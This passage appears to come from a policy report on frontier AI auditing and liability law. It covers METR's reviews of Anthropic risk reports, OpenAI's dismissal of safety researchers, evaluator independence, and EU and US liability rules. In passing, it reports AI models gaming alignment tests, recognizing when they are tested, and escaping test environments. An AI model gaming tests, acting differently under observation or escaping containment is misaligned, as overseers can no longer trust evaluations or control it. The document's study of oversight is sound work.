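These ratings measure what companies write, so a careful company that publishes little can score worse than a careless one that writes good policies. Outsiders can't rate the most important documents under the Code, because companies send their full model reports only to the AI Office.

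Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A company may report that its model did well on an alignment test, but training may only have taught the model to do well on such tests. Even an auditor who confirmed the score would not have learned much about the danger.

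### What the withheld evidence changed

METR has probably seen more of this hidden evidence than any other outside group. It read an unredacted draft for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

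The October review of Anthropic's August report is the most useful for judging public disclosures, because METR had read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

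Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall rating stayed at "low", but one of the main reasons for it was weakened. This matters because the model's limited ability protects people only until the company builds a more capable one, and a reader of the public version might have expected the monitoring to keep working after that.

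This was a fairly light review, which Jurkovic and colleagues based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. A company facing a more damaging review might redact or block it.

For its next assessment, METR saw much more evidence but could publish a much smaller share of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. The public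 therefore has to rely on METR's judgment, because other experts can't see the evidence they would need to challenge it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company's duties under its own framework can depend on whether a model has crossed such a threshold, so even a seemingly simple audit of whether the company kept its promises may require the auditor to make a technical judgment on which experts disagree.

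METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. State laws already require companies to describe the kind of material they redact, but the company writes that description. Lawmakers could give auditors the same right METR had with almost no risk to trade secrets, and readers would at least know when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence.

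### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published its findings in late August. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

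In an open letter on October 8, the three dismissed OpenAI safety researchers denied mishandling information. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also wrote that messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was part of that job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

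OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say what information the researchers had shared or which policy they had broken, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

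Whistleblower laws may not help in a case like this. As safety researchers, the three might belong to the narrow group that California's SB 53 covers, but the law does not protect reports to a private evaluator such as METR, even one the company invited in. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also wouldn't protect employees who answer an auditor's questions candidly.

Companies need to be able to punish employees who leak their secrets. Lawmakers could allow for this by requiring each evaluation agreement to state what employees may share and how, and forbidding retaliation against anyone who follows those terms in good faith. Without such a rule, even a justified dismissal can make the remaining staff cautious, because they don't know what they are allowed to share. Evaluators who get only cautious answers may then miss the problems they are looking for.

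### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access to its tools and systems much like that of its own staff. The team's six members have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess.

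When Amodei proposed the arrangement in September, he compared it to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has also acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with similarly close ties to a client would have to hand the audit to someone else.

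The strongest criticism is that METR has no authority to insist on access. Anthropic invited it and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't turn away its supervisors. The FRONTIER Act could solve this by fining companies that refuse access. Some critics worry more about the social ties between METR and Anthropic. METR has repeatedly published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, although nobody can see what a less friendly evaluator would have written.

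Government supervisors can get too close to companies as well. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to review its bank supervision, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Putting evaluators on the public payroll would therefore not be enough to keep them independent.

Letting a company choose and pay its own auditor is riskier still, and there is unusually good evidence of this from India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their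 pollution.

AI auditing could adopt much of this design. Illinois and New York already collect fees from large developers, and those fees could pay for auditors assigned by the state. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests. This would be harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, because two good teams can get different results from the same model, but it would at least expose an auditor who had skipped the work.

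Fathom, the nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, relies more on competition and the threat of losing a license. Competition and government recognition did not make credit rating agencies reliable before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage investments the banks were selling, and could switch to a more generous agency. The largest agencies, which the US government recognized, gave top ratings to many investments that collapsed in the crisis. Licensing verifiers is useful only if officials check their work before a disaster and are willing to revoke a license.

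### Access and standards

Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publication can't replace outside checks, because much of the important evidence is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks of the company, using methods meant to work even if it tries to deceive the auditors.

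Labels like these would help readers judge how much to rely on an audit. The White House accord does not distinguish between a quick review of records and a year of deep access. METR's team at Anthropic has unusually deep access but uses systems that Anthropic controls, so its audit would probably not reach the top level.

Even when evaluators have access to a model, its good behavior in tests is only weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere, because models often recognize tests. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that the company may have underestimated this problem. Records of what models did during real work can help, as the transcripts did at Anthropic, but only if the evaluator gets a complete set.

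Evaluators also need a standard to apply. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Cotra thinks the field isn't ready for much of this, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing ideas about what could go wrong and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could challenge the conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were too lenient.

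METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came close to this, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, Anthropic's redactions showed how hard it would be to do this every time. Companies are likely to share their most sensitive material only if they can keep it out of the published report, so evaluators who refuse those terms may learn less.

Cotra is probably right about the hardest risks, but lawmakers don't have to wait for the science on every risk. An auditor can already check whether a company kept complete logs, limited access to its weights or cut off a test environment from the internet. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the company believed had no internet connection, and a fairly ordinary inspection might have caught the mistake. Lawmakers could set firm standards for such precautions now and require evaluators to explain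 their evidence where no standard exists.

### Are there enough evaluators?

If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total, nearly as many as the EU's AI Office had working on AI safety in July. Finding that many people is possible, but they would have to understand how models are trained and how tests go wrong, and a single team would rarely include experts on both viruses and computer networks.

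To spread the work, Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Large consulting firms could probably add staff faster than a nonprofit, but they may also want to sell other services to the companies they check. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies whose books they audit. Illinois has no such rule for AI auditors.

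The shortage also makes strict independence harder. Many of the people who can judge a frontier model have worked at one of the companies or know people who work there, so a rule that excluded all of them would leave few auditors. At first, it would be more practical to require a waiting period after leaving a company and public disclosure of personal ties. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, which gives the profession time to grow, but the companies that signed the accord set themselves a four-week deadline to hire an auditor.

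## How the duties relate to liability for harm

If a developer breaks its safety framework, the state may be able to fine it, but a fine does not compensate people injured by the developer's model. To get compensation, they normally have to sue under older law on accidents and defective products. In such a lawsuit, showing that the developer broke a duty in the new AI laws may help the victim prove the case, and showing that it met the duty may help its defense.

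### Fines and compensation

A developer can be fined for a violation that harms nobody, but it owes compensation only for harm. For example, a large developer that skips a safety test promised in its framework can owe California up to $1 million. If its model then causes $200 million in damage, the victims can seek the full amount, but they must show that the company is legally responsible. A company can also owe compensation without having broken any AI law, since it may have kept every promise in a framework that required too little care.

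The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't give injured people a private right of action (a right to sue under the statute itself). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes this for Illinois. The EU AI Act doesn't give victims a claim for compensation either.

California is suing OpenAI under general law over the Hugging Face attack. A court order to change OpenAI's practices could protect future victims but, like a fine, it wouldn't repay Hugging Face for the cost of dealing with the break-in. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover that money, although it could use evidence made public in the state's case.

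### Negligence, strict liability and causation

Negligence is harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarizes California's rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". The victim must prove that the company owed them a duty to be careful, that it failed in that duty, and that this failure caused their injury.

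Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. If a car's brakes fail because of a defect, the manufacturer pays even if it built the car with great care. The victim still has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the harm, and it is often unclear what counts as a defect in an AI model. For example, a model that refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack may be safer than all its competitors and still help someone shut down a hospital.

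Causation has two parts. If a model gave a poisoner a recipe, a court would first ask whether the poisoning would have happened without the model, as it might have if the same recipe was easy to find in a library. The court would then ask whether the link between the model and the poisoning is close enough to hold the developer responsible. Courts sometimes decide that a criminal's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation, but they are less likely to do so if that act was exactly what the developer should have guarded against.

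### Four ways a duty can affect a lawsuit

A breach can count as evidence of fault. In California, courts presume that someone who broke a safety law was negligent if lawmakers meant the law to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. Courts in New York and Illinois also give weight to such breaches. A victim can often rely on the breach even when the statute creates no private right of action, though the breach must still have caused the injury.

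Compliance can be a partial defense. A developer might show that outside experts tested its model and found the safeguards adequate. The court would consider this but could still find the developer careless, for example because it ignored a later warning.

A safe harbor goes further by protecting a company that meets a stated standard, even if it was careless in some other way. This gives companies certainty and a strong reason to meet the standard but little reason to exceed it, so the value of a safe harbor depends on how good the standard is.

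A duty can also have no effect on a lawsuit. For example, a developer that leaves a supported language out of a transparency report may have broken the law, but the omission is irrelevant to a lawsuit over a cyberattack.

| Instrument | Can an injured person sue under it? | Effect on other claims for compensation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Some breaches may lead a court to presume a defect | In force |
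| EU Code of Practice | No | Following it may be evidence of care, but is no safe harbor | Voluntary |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national law | Leaves other national claims in place | Covers products marketed after December 8, 2026 |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws | No | A breach may be evidence of negligence | California's in force; the others take effect January 1, 2027 |
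| California SB 813 | No | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No | Safe harbor for developers in the largest disasters | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 22, 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Displaces state law only where they conflict | In a Senate committee |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Only licensed verifiers, for willful misconduct | Keeps general state law; protects verifiers from almost all other claims | In a House committee |
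| White House accord | No | None stated | Voluntary |

A duty of care, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 or the Senate draft of September 2026, would give courts a clearer starting point for deciding liability than a duty to publish a framework does, but it wouldn't automatically give victims a right to sue.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive that left doubt about whether software was a product. The new rules originally covered products marketed after December 9, 2026, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made them start one day earlier, so they cover a model released on December 9.

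A model released before then stays under the 1985 rules unless it changes substantially. According to the introductory notes in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a substantial change through an update or an AI system's continued learning counts as a new release. A developer therefore can't keep a substantially changed model under the 1985 rules by calling the new version an update.

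The directive covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. If another company builds a model into its own product, the model can count as a component, and a victim may be able to sue both companies. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

The directive does not treat information as a product, which could complicate claims over chatbot answers. If a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of medicine, the developer may argue that the harm came from information, as it would with a mistake in an e-book. The victim can reply that the software that produced the answer was defective. The victim seems to have the better argument, since the directive expressly covers software that causes damage when it runs, but courts will have to settle the point.

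Only people can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a cyberattack. People can recover losses from death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses are not enough on their own to support a claim.

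A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Warnings don't excuse a dangerous design. A manufacturer that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behavior can be liable for that behavior. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, and national law can't cap it.

### How a victim can prove a defect

Someone injured by an AI model usually can't see its test results or the developer's internal warnings. Under the directive, once the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document.

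Documents that developers produce to meet their frontier AI duties could become evidence in liability claims. A court could order a company that has signed the EU Code of Practice to give the victim the relevant parts of its test records and of the full model report it sent to the AI Office.

The court presumes a defect if:

- the developer doesn't disclose the evidence it has to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered
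- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

If the victim has shown a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Victims don't have to explain how the AI system works to qualify for this lower standard. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

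The developer isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore argue that the directive doesn't cover models that escaped from tests, just as they could argue that the AI Act's market rules don't apply.

A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time. Showing that the developer itself didn't know is not enough. This defense could matter more for AI than for most products, because even experts can't fully explain why a model behaves as it does.

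Countries can limit the defense for undiscoverable defects, and they have to put the directive into national law before people can fully rely on it. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws and eight other countries had published bills. Finland's draft leaves out the defense, while Germany's keeps it. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

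### Does breaking the AI Act create a presumption of defect?

Some breaches of the AI Act probably trigger the presumption, but not all. It applies when the product itself fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. The Act's rules for high-risk systems fit this well. The European Union gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required ability to log its own operation, and the Act requires such logging for high-risk AI. The high-risk rules, however, don't start to apply until December 2027 or later.

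The presumption is harder to apply to the articles on general-purpose models, because they mostly regulate what the developer does. If a company breaks Article 53 by publishing no summary of its training data, and a criminal later uses its model to help disable a hospital's computers, the presumption should not apply, because the missing summary has nothing to do with the attack.

Suppose instead that the company broke Article 55 by releasing the model with almost no safeguards against cyberattacks. The victim can argue that the duty to reduce systemic risks exists partly to protect people's health and safety, and that weak safeguards make the product defective. The company can reply that Article 55 sets no specific requirement for the product and deals with large-scale risks, not injuries to individual patients. The victim's argument seems stronger if the injury comes from a large attack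 of the kind Article 55 covers, but the outcome is uncertain until a court decides.

Article 55 also sets no level of acceptable risk, so the victim would have to prove a breach before benefiting from the presumption. A European Commission decision to fine the developer would help a great deal. Without one, the victim could still ask the court to consider Article 55 when deciding what safety the public was entitled to expect.

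The Code of Practice is voluntary, so breaking it doesn't create the presumption. Following it doesn't protect a company from liability either. The directive excuses a defect that results from complying with a legal requirement, but a developer could rarely show that complying with the AI Act made its model defective.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people bringing fault-based claims under national law. If a company had breached certain duties, including some in the AI Act, and the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused that output. The victim would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

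In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Supporters of withdrawal argued that the Product Liability Directive already helped victims and that companies had enough new AI rules to comply with. Axel Voss, who was leading work on the proposal in the European Parliament, objected.

That argument works fairly well for someone with a physical injury, but badly for a business that loses money in a cyberattack or a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover the business's or the applicant's losses, so they have to rely on other laws, which often differ from country to country. In Germany, for example, someone can claim damages over the breach of a law meant to protect people like them, but whether Article 55 is such a law is unsettled.

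### California's SB 813 and the vanishing shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a safe harbor. Under the March 2025 version, a private organization approved by the attorney general could certify an AI model or application. If a certified model or application caused an injury, its developer would have had a complete defense unless the victim alleged intentional misconduct. Fathom, the nonprofit that later supported the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier.

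The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that immunity gives companies less reason to plan carefully and makes injured people bear losses they didn't cause. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which often disagree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

A later version replaced the complete defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A victim could have overcome that presumption with enough evidence of carelessness. Amendments then removed the presumption too, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The Senate approved the final version 39 to 0, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

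The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations. Developers don't have to use these organizations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Failing to meet such a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable.

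This compromise is sensible because a good audit should count in the developer's favor, but an auditor can miss a problem and the company can change the model afterward. However, it gives developers less reason to pay for a voluntary audit. A company confident in its safety may still want the evidence, but a careless one may prefer not to create a document that a victim could use against it.

### Illinois SB 3444

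Illinois considered a much broader shield in SB 3444, which would protect developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly would require a developer to follow its published safety protocol before releasing the model and to publish a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

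The bill's liability shield would apply only to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. If a company's carelessness helped someone release a virus that killed 99 people, injured nobody else and caused less than $1 billion in damage, the families could sue for negligence, but they couldn't if it killed 100. There is an argument for limiting liability in disasters too large to insure, but this bill would remove liability entirely in the cases where the most people needed compensation.

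The conditions for protection are also weak. The developer would write its own protocol, and the bill sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that already had such a protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU Code or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, even if the models failed the tests.

The Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The bill will expire in January 2027 unless the legislature passes it first.

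### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin (D-IL) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would treat AI systems as products and make it easier to sue AI companies. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI systems to a defective toy car and asked why parents could sue over the car but not over an AI system.

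Under the bill, victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. They would have to show that their claim was more likely true than not and that the developer's conduct or product was closely enough linked to their injury. According to PolicyRisk's *S2937*, the bill also treats violations of safety laws as defects. If a court counted SB 53 as a safety law, a developer that broke its own framework could face a federal claim from someone hurt as a result.

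State attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue. The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this could be unfair to companies that couldn't have known the rules when they acted. A company that uses someone else's AI system could be liable for unauthorized modifications or misuse, but could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and able to pay.

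The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. It gained two more cosponsors in March 2026, but PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still lists it in the Judiciary Committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

### Immunity for the FRONTIER Act's verifiers

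The FRONTIER Act would not protect developers from lawsuits or give victims a new claim against them. Its preemption clause preserves state laws that apply generally and don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability. Victims could also cite the federal duties as a measure of reasonable care.

The independent verification organizations that assess the largest developers would have much more protection. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed verifier would be immune from claims over losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception is for a death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct. A business that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the verifier, even if the verifier had committed willful misconduct.

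The exception for willful misconduct is very narrow. The bill borrows its definition from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The verifier must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, known it had no justification, and ignored a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They couldn't demand the verifier's internal documents until the verifier had a chance to get the case dismissed.

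Suppose a verifier skips half its planned tests to save money, approves a model, and the model helps someone release a virus. The verifier was careless and perhaps reckless, but it probably had no wrongful aim beyond saving money, so the victims' families would likely lose a lawsuit against it. The government could still revoke its license.

Supporters of immunity reasonably worry that without any protection, there might be no verifiers. A verifier that earns $20 million a year can't accept the risk of a $50 billion lawsuit, and no insurer would cover the full amount. But Congress could cap a verifier's liability at several times its annual fees and require insurance up to the cap. That would keep verifiers in business while making serious carelessness expensive. Near-total immunity is especially hard to justify when the developer pays the verifier.

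### One patient in Germany and California

Suppose Cedar, the imaginary developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, releases a model in January 2027. Cedar promises in its safety framework to retest the model's cyberattack safeguards after every major update, but it skips the test once to meet a launch date. A gang then uses the model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. Nora, a patient there, gets her treatment too late and can never work again.

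If the hospital is in Germany and Germany has put the directive into law, Nora can claim for her injury, but the hospital can't claim for its computers. She first has to make a plausible case, perhaps with a police report showing that the gang used Cedar's model. The court can then order Cedar to hand over its test records. If Cedar refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective.

The records would show the skipped test. Nora could argue that Cedar broke Article 55 and ask for a presumption on that basis too. Cedar would struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered the weakness, since the skipped test might have revealed it. The gang's crime doesn't reduce Cedar's liability if a defect in the model also caused the injury. Cedar's best defense is to show that its model made no difference, for example because the gang already had working attack software and used the model only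 to tidy it up.

If the hospital is in California, Nora would probably sue for negligence and perhaps for a defective product. American courts haven't settled when AI software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app, but other judges may disagree. If Nora's claim survives the early stages, she can demand Cedar's documents and question its staff under oath. These powers are often broader than a German claimant's.

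Cedar violated SB 53 by skipping the test, so Nora could ask the court to presume negligence. Cedar has a good argument that lawmakers did not mean the statute to prevent this kind of injury, because the gang directed the attack and the law's definition of catastrophic risk therefore probably doesn't cover it. Nora could still use the skipped test as ordinary evidence of carelessness, because Cedar had recognized the danger and promised to check for it.

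Nora would then have to prove that the test would have found the weakness, that Cedar would have fixed it, and that the gang would have failed without the model. A presumption might give her little help on these points. Cedar would also argue that it isn't responsible for a stranger's crime. A clean SB 813 audit could help Cedar but wouldn't end the case. Under the first version of that bill, a valid certificate would have defeated her negligence claim.

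Nora probably has a better chance of proving her case in Germany, but an American jury might award her more money. In both countries, the outcome depends heavily on what Cedar recorded and whether investigators can trace the attack to its model.

### Could liability replace the duties?

The best argument for relying on liability is that developers know more about their models than lawmakers do. If developers have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to find the most effective safeguards, including ones that no law mentions. For example, if a $10 million filter would reduce the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point, it would save $20 million in expected damages. A company that had to pay for the accident would install the filter even if no rule required it.

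Liability also covers gaps in the frontier AI laws. A developer too small to be fined under California's law can still face a negligence claim. So can a company whose model injures one person, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people when the harm is measured by casualties. Courts can apply the standard of reasonable care to new dangers before legislatures write rules for them.

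But the incentive weakens when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in assets, and its model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. A $1 billion safeguard that halved that chance would save society $5 billion in expected harm. It would save the company only $150 million, because the company can't lose more than it has, so a company that cared only about money would leave the safeguard out.

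Even if lawmakers required insurance, no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages in smaller cases when the developer also risked an uninsurable disaster. This would make companies pay for some of the danger in advance. It would work only if small accidents happened before large ones and resembled them, and judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened.

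The other major obstacle is proving that an AI model contributed to the harm. If someone releases an engineered virus, investigators may never learn which model the person used, or whether they used one at all. Victims would then have no developer to sue. The duties in the AI laws can help, because logs, test records and incident reports make it easier to trace harm to a particular model. A lawsuit can also take years, which is too slow to stop attackers who are already using a model.

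Compensation does little after the worst disasters, because money can't bring back the dead and there may be no working courts to award it. The EU directive lets countries use compensation schemes when the responsible company is bankrupt, preferably schemes not funded with public money, but no scheme could cover a global pandemic.

Many countries make nuclear plant operators strictly liable for accidents and require them to carry insurance, but also license and inspect the plants. AI developers need both liability and oversight for the same reason. Liability works well for ordinary injuries, where the victim can identify the company and the company can pay, but the largest dangers require safeguards that someone checks before harm occurs.
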